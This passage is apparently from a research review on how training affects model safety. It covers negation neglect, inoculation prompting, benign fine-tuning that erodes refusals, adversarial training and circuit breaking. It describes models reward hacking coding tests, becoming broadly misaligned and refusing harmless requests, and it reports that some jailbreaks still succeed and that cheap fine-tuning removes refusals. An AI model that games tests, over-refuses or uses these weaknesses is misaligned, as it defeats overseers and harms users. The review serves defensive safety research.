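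The models often acted on notices they had judged untrustworthy. With no added message, they carried out between 27% and 99% of the harmful actions in notices they had rated 3 or lower on a seven-point scale. Similarly, the people who watched a video about emotional manipulation failed to apply the lesson to their social media feeds. Some of the models' behaviour was reasonable, because they had no way to check a claim about a changed meeting time and the user had told them to act on it. When users only forwarded a notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately, harmful actions fell by almost half, but so did the completion of genuine requests.

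The two studies are easier to reconcile if recognising a falsehood and acting on that judgement are separate skills. Modzelewski and colleagues tested only whether the models could recognise falsehoods. In Kanaan and colleagues' tests, the warnings and refuted examples made all five models better at telling false notices from genuine ones, but the models' actions did not always improve to match.

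### Do people make the same mistake?

People tend to judge a statement as truer when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for publication bias, they estimated that repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations.

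The effect reversed when people first read a statement alongside some sign that it was false. Repeated statements then seemed less true than new ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The strength of the reversal depended on the kind of sign they saw, although some of these estimates come from very few results.

| Sign that the statement was false | Effect of repetition on truth ratings (standard deviations) | Number of results |
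|---|---|---|
| None | +0.43 | 287 |
| Label such as "false" | +0.04 | 5 |
| Wording such as "it is unlikely that" | −0.57 | 7 |
| Unreliable source | −0.73 | 16 |
| Feedback straight after the statement | −0.91 | 2 |
| Feedback later | −1.12 | 7 |

A plain label roughly cancelled the effect of repetition in people, but almost all of the effect remained in models despite Mayne and colleagues' warnings. Phrases expressing doubt also worked on people but not on models.

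General warnings are less reliable than labels on particular statements. Ye and colleagues found that telling people in advance that some statements might be false made no clear difference. But *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect* (Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani, 2026) found that warnings made people more sceptical at the first reading and reduced the credibility that statements gained from repetition. Labels that only hint at reliability may also be too weak. In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, labelling statements as advertising or as scientific studies had no significant effect on how true people later judged them to be.

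People may differ from models in being able to judge a statement as they read it. When participants had to rate each statement's truth at the first reading, repetition raised later ratings by only 0.10 standard deviations. Ordinary training has no such step, because the model only predicts the next token. Slocum and colleagues suggest that models may not use their ability to recognise false documents while learning from them. Alternatively, models may recognise the documents as false but learn the claims anyway.

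The comparison with people is loose. Most of the human studies used obscure trivia that participants saw only a few times, and repetition did not reliably increase belief in extremely implausible statements. The models trained on a large number of documents about a single claim. No study has asked people to read thousands of articles about one false claim, such as Ed Sheeran winning a gold medal, with a warning on each article.

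### Would it happen in pretraining?

If Negation Neglect worked the same way in pretraining, models should believe that Harry Potter is a real person, and they don't. Pretraining differs from these experiments in ways that could explain this. Pretraining data includes the Harry Potter novels, but also reviews, interviews and encyclopedia articles that describe them as novels. One of the researchers behind Negation Neglect recalls a test in which half the documents supported a claim and half denied it, with the negation in the same sentence as the claim. The belief rate for the least plausible claims was close to zero. The main experiments also used brief training on one claim, while pretraining mixes each claim with a vast amount of other text.

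Models may also learn during pretraining which sources to trust, as *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) proposed. A false document written like a serious news article might then seem reliable despite its warning. Such warnings are also rare on the web, so a model may have had little chance to learn what they imply. Mayne and colleagues tried to teach models this on a small scale and got mixed or negative results, but it may take many more examples. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that a model trained to accept any claim inside a special tag became more likely to do so as the number of training claims increased.

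A model can sometimes identify a claim as fiction without being told. One of the researchers trained Kimi K2.5 on documents saying that an earthquake had destroyed San Francisco in 2023. The model often mentioned the earthquake in its reasoning, then dismissed it as the plot of the disaster film *San Andreas*. Adding warnings to the documents did not seem to make this more common, perhaps because a warning does not give the model a familiar story to link the claim to.

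However, pretraining does not always teach models to distinguish true claims from ones that merely sound true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a test in which the model saw examples of obvious truths and falsehoods in its prompt, then judged surprising truths and common misconceptions. Its performance rose and fell during pretraining instead of improving steadily.

Retracted scientific papers offer a natural test, because publishers often leave the text online with a short notice at the top. In rough early experiments by Mayne and colleagues, some models repeated a retracted paper's conclusions when asked about its subject, but said the paper had been retracted when asked about the paper itself. This looks like Negation Neglect, but the models may also have read copies of the paper without the notice. A proper test would pretrain models from scratch on the same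 false claims in different formats.

Until someone runs that test, rewriting harmful text seems safer than adding a warning to unchanged text. Maini and colleagues required every sentence of their rewritten documents to be safe on its own, which rules out the format that misled Mayne and colleagues' models. Maini and colleagues' markers do leave harmful passages intact, but SafeBeam only requires the model to predict the markers, not to disbelieve the passages.

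## Does asking for bad behaviour during training prevent it afterwards?

Asking a model for bad behaviour during training can reduce that behaviour afterwards. It can work better than putting a warning in front of the bad examples, which does not reliably stop a model from learning the behaviour. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to misbehave to the bad training examples, then leave it out when people use the model. Without the instruction, the model usually misbehaves much less than one trained on the same examples in the ordinary way. But the behaviour often returns when a prompt resembles the instruction, and sometimes when the resemblance is hard to see.

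Nearly all of this evidence is about propensities. The method leaves whatever the model knows in place.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, researchers found that models trained to write insecure code also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly.

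In the usual test, a model answers eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and another model judges the answers. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% when the prompt also evoked coding.

The training examples don't have to be harmful. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced the effect in GPT-4.1 with examples of unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos.

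Shielding is hard to apply in reinforcement learning because some bad examples come from the model itself. The model attempts tasks, and training reinforces the attempts that score well. If the scoring has a loophole, the model may learn to exploit it, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model might pass a coding test by making the program quit before the test runs. Models that learn to cheat like this can also become broadly misaligned.

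### One example with and without the instruction

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently developed the same method and described it in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained models to solve programming problems with code that simply returns the one answer the test checks for. The table shows an invented example.

| Version | Prompt | Answer in the training data |
|---|---|---|
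| Ordinary training | Write a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Test: given 3 and 7, it should return 7. | A function that always returns 7 |
| Inoculation prompting | The same problem and test, with an added instruction to write code that passes this test but gives wrong answers for other numbers | A function that always returns 7 |

The answer is the same in both versions. From the first, the model learns to cheat when asked for a working function, and from the second it learns to cheat when asked to cheat, which it may already do.

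The method has little in common with psychological inoculation except the name. The instruction only limits where the behaviour appears. McGuire's refutations explained what was wrong with an argument, but the example doesn't explain why cheating is wrong, and nobody trains the model to resist a user who asks it to cheat.

### Why the instruction might work

Training changes a model more when the next token in an example is less expected. If the model gives that token a probability *p*, each step raises the token's score in proportion to 1 − *p*. Suppose the model gives a cheating answer a probability of 1% after an ordinary request, so the increase is proportional to 0.99. If an instruction to cheat raises the probability to 90%, the increase is proportional to only 0.10, so there is much less pressure to change how the model behaves in general. A warning against cheating would probably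 lower the probability, which may be why warnings and requests have such different effects.

Tan and colleagues found that the meaning of the instruction matters. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in code prevented emergent misalignment from insecure code, while a similar one that mentioned only writing code did not. In another experiment, they taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, then trained it on Spanish answers in capital letters with the instruction "You are Bob." This reduced the model's later use of Spanish about as well as an instruction to speak Spanish did. Using a character called Alice, who writes in capitals, worked less well against capitals.

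A competing explanation is that the model may tie everything it learns to the instruction, because any fixed instruction makes the training prompts look different from ordinary ones. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the apparent benefit to this effect. The effect probably doesn't explain all of the benefit, because Wichers and colleagues got much worse results from unrelated instructions, such as one not to write code in C#.

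### Which instructions protect best?

Wichers and colleagues turned the first explanation into a simple model. Suppose we can measure a trait, such as cheating, on a scale from 0 to 100. They assume that training brings the trait, in the presence of the instruction, to the level shown in the training data. The change in the model's behaviour *without* the instruction is then

change = *k* × (level in the training data − level the instruction already produces)

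Here *k* is the share of the change that carries over to ordinary prompts. Suppose the training data shows bad behaviour at a level of 90, and the original model's level on ordinary prompts is 10. Training without an instruction raises the model to 90. If an instruction produces a level of 70 before training and *k* is 1, training adds 20 points and the ordinary level ends at 30. If the instruction produces 90, training adds nothing and the ordinary level stays at 10.

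Across 32 combinations of traits and training conditions in GPT-4.1 mini, *k* was usually close to 1. In the same experiments, when the training answers were playful and brief, asking for brevity prevented the model from becoming brief but let it become playful. But when the answers were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness also stopped the model from learning empathy, which the researchers wanted to teach. Playful answers tend to be empathetic, so the instruction had already produced some of that empathy.

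The formula predicts that an instruction will protect better if it produces more of the bad behaviour before training. Wichers and colleagues tested this in four settings. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship.

| Model | Behaviour to prevent | Correlation between eliciting the behaviour and preventing it |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral Instruct | Cheating on programming tests | 0.57 |
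| Gemma 2B Instruct | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer in mathematics | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2 7B | Writing abusive replies on Reddit | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Rating restaurant reviews higher for mentioning ambience | 0.90 |

The prediction failed for the base version of Qwen 2 7B, another model trained on the programming problems. None of the four instructions made it cheat before training, so by the formula none should have helped. After training with two of the four, it solved more problems correctly than before, even though every solution it had trained on was a cheat. Because it was a base model, it may have learned to follow the instruction only partway through training.

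Small changes in wording also matter more than the formula suggests. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well against agreeing with wrong answers, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

### Preventing the behaviour or preventing its spread

Tan and colleagues showed how selective the method can be by training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics answers written in Spanish, all in capitals. When the training instruction asked for capitals, the model later wrote Spanish without the capitals in 96% to 100% of its answers. When the instruction asked for Spanish, the model later wrote English in capitals in only 35% of answers under one test prompt and 75% under another.

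They then used a single instruction during training, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", to prevent emergent misalignment caused by insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes. It almost eliminated misaligned answers in GPT-4.1 in all three cases, but the models still wrote insecure code. Because the instruction described malice in general, it stopped the narrow habit from spreading without removing it. Wichers and colleagues' instructions described the specific habit and reduced it.

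Developers therefore have to know which behaviour they want to prevent. Wichers and colleagues also found early signs that the protection weakens with longer training, perhaps because the model starts to interpret the instruction differently.

### Reinforcement learning

Both October 2025 papers used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning, and that the company had begun using the method to train Claude. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) notes that Anthropic later used the method for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

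An independent test supports the result. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with faulty tests, where the way to pass was to cheat. The model learned to cheat and became more misaligned in other situations, including one where it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. When the training prompt included "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", the model still learned to cheat but behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never learned to. But a team at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit in the models it tested, so the effect may depend on the model or the tasks.

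Jose and Stastny also tried teaching the idea in advance, which would help a developer who could not control the later training. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even in debates. But after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than it was without the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without them.

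The researchers suspect that the documents could not override the link the model had learned in pretraining between cheating and bad character. The effect did carry over when documents linked cheating to a new trait, a preference for judging actions by their consequences. The model appeared to have absorbed the documents in both cases, so asking about its beliefs would not have revealed which method worked.

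### When the behaviour comes back

Tan and colleagues found that their inoculated models became misaligned again when the system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, was "You are evil". That is unsurprising, since the prompt is an instruction to behave badly. But "You write insecure code" and even "You write secure code" also had this effect.

Dubiński and colleagues found triggers that sound even more innocent. A GPT-4.1 model trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction gave misaligned answers when told it was "a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompt did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

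In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on data that led it to give its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used a particular format. They inoculated against this with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most of the inoculated models gave that name in at most 1% of answers. When given the training instruction, they gave it almost every time, far more often than models trained without inoculation. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could also bring the name back. Far fewer prompts did so after training with a different instruction, so the wording of the training instruction matters here as well.

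A prompt's wording alone is a poor predictor of whether it will trigger the bad behaviour. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on five sets of bad advice. The inoculated models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training instruction. Across many prompts, the best predictor of misalignment was how closely the model's internal activity resembled its activity during training. The rank correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.67 for similarity of meaning. When they inoculated models against writing in capitals, the correlations were 0.90 and −0.24. A developer could use this measure to look for triggers before release, although the correlation does not prove that similar activity causes the behaviour.

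Like inoculation, diluting bad training data with harmless data can produce a model that passes a safety test but still misbehaves on other prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but 25% were misaligned when the prompt asked for the answer in a code template.

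These results don't directly contradict Anthropic's, because Anthropic tested its models without the training instruction. Its training also differed in ways that seem to help. When GPT-4.1 trained on false answers it had written itself, as happens in reinforcement learning, the training instruction brought back misalignment in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate fell from 18.4% in the original experiment to 6.3% with answers from a model that had reasoned first, and to 3.1% when the training data included the reasoning. Most of that drop came before the reasoning text was added, so something else about those answers must have helped too.

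### Inoculation adapters

Riché and colleagues try to avoid the triggers by replacing the instruction with an adapter, a small set of weights added to a model. They train one adapter on examples of only the bad behaviour. They then attach it, keep it fixed, and train a second adapter on the data they want the model to learn from. The first adapter already produces the bad behaviour, so training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. Before release, they remove the first and keep the second.

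Training with adapters also works when a prompt cannot produce the behaviour. In one test, models were trained on French text written in a cipher that the model could not write on request. Inoculation prompting failed to stop it from learning the cipher, while the models trained with adapters learned French without reliably learning the cipher. This is the only experiment here about a capability, and it involved preventing a model from learning a new skill rather than removing one it already had.

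Riché and colleagues looked for triggers using prompts that negated the inoculation instruction, copied its structure, shared its keywords or mentioned the subject of the training data. All four kinds brought back bad behaviour after inoculation prompting. In the same three experiments, they found no new triggers with the basic adapter. An automated search for harmful prompts found none either, which is encouraging but can't rule them out.

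The basic adapter also suppressed more of what the researchers wanted the model to learn. Two variants that adjust the adapter's strength during training kept more of it but left more triggers. Across nine experiments, the adapters offered a better balance than the alternatives on average, though the margins of error were wide. Africa and Holmes later tested the basic adapter on three other models trained on reckless sports advice. It weakened the trigger in two, but all three lost the trait the researchers wanted to keep, giving historical background.

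### An instruction that nobody can type

Africa and Holmes's solution is to inoculate with a new token that does not exist in ordinary text. They train the token to stand for the bad behaviour while the rest of the model stays fixed, then use it as the whole training instruction. They delete it before release so that users cannot type it.

They tested this on the programming task that Wichers and colleagues had used. The table shows how often each model cheated on new problems, with and without a request to cheat.

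| Model | Request to cheat | Original model | Ordinary training | Inoculation prompting | New token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | No | – | 96.3% | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | Yes | 31.5% | 96.1% | 75.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | No | – | 98.5% | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Yes | 96.9% | 97.5% | 80.1% | 73.7% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | No | – | 87.1% | 5.7% | 5.6% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Yes | 40.1% | 93.6% | 80.9% | 10.4% |

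Inoculation prompting nearly eliminated cheating when nobody asked for it. Part of the drop may have come from the honest solutions that both inoculated versions were also trained on. When asked to cheat, inoculated Qwen and OLMo did so about twice as often as the original models. The new token removed that increase. Gemma cheated almost every time it was asked to even before training, so its high rates afterwards do not show that suppressed cheating had returned.

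For emergent misalignment, after inoculation prompting, typing the English instruction produced misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time, compared with at most 8% after training with the token. The token did not help against abusive replies or agreement with wrong answers. OLMo again lost part of the trait the researchers wanted to keep.

The bad behaviour is still in the model, and it returns if someone puts the token back. Even without the token, an automated search that used the model's weights found prompts that restored much of the behaviour in Gemma and some of it in OLMo, but not in Qwen.

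Another method, gradient routing, sends what the model learns from bad examples into separate weights that the developer then deletes. It usually left less bad behaviour than the token did, but it could delete useful learning. For example, after training on sports advice, Gemma gave historical background in 13% of its answers with gradient routing and 89% with the token. A developer who publishes a model's weights might still prefer gradient routing, because a hidden behaviour is easier to recover than a deleted one. Africa and Holmes tested only prompt-based attacks, so we don't know how much fine-tuning an attacker would need to restore the behaviour after either method.

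## Does fine-tuning on attacks protect better than fine-tuning on safe examples alone?

Fine-tuning a model only on safe examples can make it less safe, whereas fine-tuning it on attacks paired with safe responses makes jailbreaks much less likely to succeed. This also helps against many attacks that weren't in the training data, but some kinds of attack still succeed more than half the time, and later retraining can undo the protection.

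The evidence on language models here is about how likely a model is to comply with harmful requests. The methods leave most of a model's knowledge in place.

### How harmless data weakens refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data could weaken its refusals. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in newer models. The researchers fine-tuned eight chat models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on harmless data to produce 138 versions. In 84 of these versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. The worst version complied with 91.7% of the requests.

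The type of data made a large difference. Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and helpful answers, weakened refusals in all 21 of the main training runs that used it. A second collection of instructions did so in 18 of 21 runs, and a set of coding instructions in 15. School mathematics problems and medical exam questions usually did little damage, although the mathematics problems raised one model's compliance by 23 to 35 points. This may be because general instructions teach a model to start helping immediately, whatever the request, while mathematics problems teach a narrower habit.

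The training procedure also matters. *RefusalGuard* (2026), like Maini and colleagues' study, reports a substantial loss of safety after mathematics training. Its models included Llama 3.1 8B, yet that model kept its refusals when Cao and colleagues trained it on mathematics.

A very small amount of data can be enough. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave some copies of Llama 3.1 8B extra refusal training, then fine-tuned the model on 100 examples from Alpaca. They compared fine-tuning all the weights with training only a small set of added weights.

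| Extra refusal training | Attack success rate before | After 100 harmless examples, all weights | After 100, added weights only | After 5,000, added weights only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| 256 examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| About 10,000 examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |

Even 10,000 examples of refusals gave little lasting protection when the later fine-tuning changed all the weights. They gave Qwen2.5 7B none, as attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time with them and 63.6% without them. Screening the later fine-tuning data didn't solve the problem either. The attack success rate still rose above 50% when Guo and colleagues chose the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety by two measures.

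Changing all the weights also lowered Llama's score on a test of general knowledge from 68.6% to 55.0%, which a company would probably notice. But Qwen lost most of its refusals while its score fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%.

### The model still recognises harm

A model that stops refusing may have lost the ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them and comply anyway. To find out which, Cao and colleagues trained simple classifiers to separate the two kinds of request using each original model's internal activity, then applied those classifiers unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

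At the last token of the request, the classifiers worked about as well as before in all 138 models. But slightly later, at the last token before the answer begins, they missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in models with weakened refusals. The more a model's compliance had risen, the less clearly its activity at that point separated harmful requests from harmless ones (rank correlation −0.87).

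Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by copying the final layer's activity from the original model into the fine-tuned one just before it answered a harmful request. This restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing over complying. Fine-tuning seems to weaken the connection between recognising harm and refusing, while leaving the recognition intact.

A small number of examples can repair that connection. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten examples of harmful requests with refusals brought the attack success rate back to 0%. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 were enough. This is a strong argument against excluding all harmful requests from fine-tuning, although the restored refusals may be just as easy to lose again.

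A developer can also add safety examples during fine-tuning. In *Two to Tango* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly select the safe responses that the current training is most likely to disrupt and use them to correct each update. On safety tests, their method's average win rate against an ordinarily fine-tuned model was at least 5.1 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative.

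### Safe pictures and unsafe image models

Harmless fine-tuning can also make an image model less safe, even when the model has never learned to refuse. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained seven versions of the same image model, each on a collection of pictures that differed in size and in the share of unsafe images. They tested each version with 10,000 descriptions, 90% of which were meant to produce something unsafe. They then fine-tuned all seven on about 3,100 attractive pictures that four classifiers had labeled safe, and tested them again.

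| Unsafe images in the original training data | Size of the collection | Unsafe output before fine-tuning | Unsafe output after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | About 8 million | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| 1.2% | About 8 million | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| 5% | About 8 million | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| 9.6% | About 8 million | 26.4% | 32.2% |
| 1.2% | 1 million | 21.5% | 29.3% |
| 9.6% | 1 million | 26.2% | 30.2% |
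| 1.2% | 100,000 | 23.5% | 33.1% |

Fine-tuning on safe pictures raised the unsafe rate every time. Among the models trained on about 8 million images, the one with the cleanest data worsened the most but remained the safest. Its advantage over the model with the most unsafe data shrank from 9.8 percentage points to 6.9.

Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the attractive pictures made the models better at drawing in general, including drawing unsafe scenes. The models also seem able to combine things they learned from safe images into an unsafe one, which would explain why even the cleanest model produced unsafe output before fine-tuning. If so, the filter had worked partly by limiting what the model could draw, and later training loosened that limit, which is closer to a change in ability than to a loss of refusals.

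The fine-tuning made about 1,600 passes through the pictures, which is unusually many for such a small set. However, a later run with one-twentieth as many steps raised the cleanest model's unsafe rate by the same 8.7 points. Unsafe output was a problem only when someone tried to produce it. Before fine-tuning, about 1% of the output for ordinary descriptions was unsafe, whichever collection the model had trained on.

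### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training repeats two steps. The developer first searches for a change to a harmful request that makes the current model comply, then trains the model to respond safely to the changed request. The developer has to search again after each round because the model now has different weaknesses.

The objective is to choose the weights θ that minimise

average over harmful requests *x* of [ max over *δ* of −log *p*(refusal | *x*, *δ*) ] + *λ* × average over harmless requests of *D*

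*δ* is a change the attacker may make, and *p* is the probability that the model refuses after that change. The "max" selects the change that makes a refusal least likely. *D* measures how far the model's answers to harmless requests have moved from the original model's, and *λ* sets how much weight *D* gets. The model should refuse even under the worst change the developer can find, while still answering harmless requests as it did before.

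Suppose a model refuses a plain request with a probability of 0.99. Its loss, −log 0.99, is only 0.01, so more training on that request will teach it very little. If a change to the request lowers the probability to 0.05, the loss rises to 3.0, and training on the altered request can teach the model much more. Neither fine-tuning on safe examples alone nor refusal training on plain requests includes such altered requests.

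Searching for changes in wording is slow, so some methods change the numbers inside the model instead. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) alters the numbers that represent the request as it enters the model. Latent adversarial training (LAT) alters the activity in later layers to bring out a harmful answer, then trains the model to resist. Each update still takes about 11 times as many passes through the model as an update in ordinary fine-tuning, according to figures in Coalson and Hong's *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026).

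### How circuit breaking works

Circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues combined with filtering, does not teach the model a particular response. As *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) describes it, the aim is to put the model's internal activity on harmful inputs at right angles to that of a frozen copy of the original. Training reduces two quantities:

- on harmful text, max(0, cos(old activity, new activity))
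- on harmless text, the distance between the old activity and the new activity

The first quantity reaches zero when the old and new activity are at right angles. Circuit breaking still exposes the model to harmful text, because the developer needs that text to identify which activity to disrupt.

### Fewer jailbreaks and more refusals

Coalson and Hong compared their method, fail-closed alignment, with four others on five chat models of 2 to 14 billion parameters. They tested the models with six kinds of jailbreak, including computer-optimised text, persuasive rewriting and disguised requests. They also tested whether the models refused harmless requests, including some that sound harmful.

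One of the other methods trains the model to switch to refusing after a harmful answer has begun. Another, DeepRefusal, blocks a direction in the model's internal activity that controls refusal, then trains the model to refuse anyway. The table gives averages across the five models.

| Training | Attack success rate | Harmless but harmful-sounding requests refused | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
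| Original models | 28.4% | 7.6% | 1.6% |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 11.1% | 41.2% | 3.2% |
| CAT | 4.5% | 53.6% | 5.3% |
| LAT | 2.1% | 38.8% | 6.0% |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 40.4% | 5.8% |
| Fail-closed alignment | 1.6% | 20.4% | 2.5% |

All the original models had received refusal training, so the first row shows how much protection that gives by itself. CAT and LAT cut the attack success rate by more than four-fifths, even though they train a model on changes to its internal numbers and the test used text jailbreaks. Recovery training looks worse mainly because it barely helped one model, Gemma 2 9B.

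Models trained with the four older methods refused roughly 40% to 50% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, compared with 8% before that training. These figures are rough because each model was tested on only 50 such requests. The comparison may also favour fail-closed alignment, whose training included 200 other requests from the same test set.

Training on attacks does not always cause more unnecessary refusals than training on refusals alone. On a different test, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), which introduced DeepRefusal, found that Llama 3 8B refused 39.5% of harmless requests after ordinary refusal training, 28.5% after LAT and 16.5% after circuit breaking. Circuit breaking had the lowest rate in three of the four models.

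### Why a refusal can be shallow

A model may understand much about right and wrong without using that understanding to decide whether to refuse. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested this in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, including versions saved earlier in training. The directions that represent moral content formed during pretraining and changed only modestly afterwards, but the direction that controls refusal mostly formed later and had only a weak precursor in the base model.

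The main experiment used 42 pairs of similar requests that called for opposite moral judgements. Reblitz-Richardson copied part of the model's activity from one request to the other, first along a single direction of moral content, then along three, eight and 16. He measured how much of the full effect on the model's moral judgement and refusal each copy reproduced.

Three directions carried 46% of the effect on moral judgement, and 16 carried 66%. For refusal, three directions carried 27% and 16 carried 24%. The model's judgement used more of the moral content as more became available, while its refusal seemed to depend mainly on a narrower signal that the request was harmful. The sample was too small to determine how much judgement and refusal differed, since a 95% interval for a related comparison included zero.

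The result also varied between models. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusal drew on moral content about as broadly as judgement did, while the result for Qwen2.5 7B was unclear. Drawing on moral content more broadly may not make refusals more robust, because Llama 3.1 8B lost most of its refusals after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples.

### Training several ways to refuse

Coalson and Hong address a different weakness, which is that refusals depend on a single direction. In the original models they examined, blocking that direction disabled most refusals. All six kinds of jailbreak weakened activity along it, by up to 83%, though they were worded differently. They call this design "fail-open" because the model complies when one part of its defence stops working.

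Their alternative builds several independent ways to refuse, over ten rounds. In each round, they:

1. find a direction that controls refusal in the current model
2. block that direction and all those found in earlier rounds
3. train the model to refuse harmful requests without using any of them.

In round *k*, the training minimises

−log *p*(refusal | harmful request, with directions *r*₁ to *r*ₖ blocked) + *λ* × *D*

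As in adversarial training, *D* measures changes in the model's answers to harmless requests, but blocked directions replace the search for the worst change to a request. Coalson and Hong trained on 5,000 harmful requests and 4,700 harmless ones, and found that setting *λ* to 1 gave the best balance.

To check that the mechanisms were independent, they blocked all ten directions at once in Llama 3 8B, and the attack success rate rose only from 0% to 1%. Each round of this model's training had blocked every earlier direction. They also trained a version in which each round blocked only the newest direction, and blocking all ten then raised the rate to 97%.

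The model probably does not have ten equally useful mechanisms. Only the first five directions were noticeably active on harmful requests, and Coalson and Hong suspect that later rounds taught the model to refuse in ways their method of finding directions cannot detect.

### Holding refusals in place during harmful fine-tuning

A company that sells fine-tuning as a service controls the training even when a customer supplies harmful data, so it can reinforce the model's refusals throughout. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeHold, a method that does this for models that write code.

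At every update, SafeHold combines the customer's data with eight fixed harmful requests and a standard refusal. It minimises

error on the customer's data + 0.6 × change in the first word + 1.0 × error on the full refusal

The second term compares the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply with the original model's. The third trains the model to write the whole refusal.

Tian and colleagues included the third term because models often begin to refuse and then comply anyway. In one harmfully fine-tuned model, the probability of a refusal at the start of the answer was above 90% for 32 requests, but the model went on to produce harmful content for 22 of them.

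Tian and colleagues then fine-tuned five models on 300 harmful examples and tested them on requests for harmful code. The average attack success rate was 95.1% without a defence and 23.1% with SafeHold, which was lower than the original models' 52.0%. The best of five other defences reduced the rate to 47.4%. When they kept SafeHold's second term but trained only the first token of the refusal, the rate was 61.7%, so most of the benefit depended on training the rest of the refusal.

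The protection extended well beyond the eight fixed requests, since none of them appeared in the tests. It also didn't seem to make the models refuse more harmless requests. Models trained with SafeHold refused 2.7% of them, compared with 4.3% for the original models. Oddly, the undefended models refused 59% of the harmless requests while complying with nearly all of the harmful ones, which makes this part of the comparison harder to interpret.

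The results are also sensitive to the settings. For one model, halving the weight on the full refusal raised the average attack success rate from 35% to 70%, and doubling the weight raised it to 59%. Each change also increased refusals of harmless requests from 0% to more than 20%. The researchers used a single random seed for these comparisons, so some of the variation may be due to chance. A company would still need to test its own settings.

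### Does the protection extend to new attacks?

McGuire's refutations gave almost no immediate protection against arguments they had not covered. Training a model on attacks gives it more protection against unfamiliar ones. CAT and LAT reduced the success of jailbreaks written in words without training on any, and circuit breaking has had similar results. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) cites an average attack success rate of 3.8% for unfamiliar single-message jailbreaks.

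In the same paper, the researchers then tested an automated attack spread over several turns of a conversation. It succeeded 54.2% of the time against a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breaking, only slightly less often than against the original model. The version with circuit breaking had refused the same requests when the researchers made them directly. Circuit breaking had therefore protected the model against many wordings of a single request, but offered little protection against a gradual attack.

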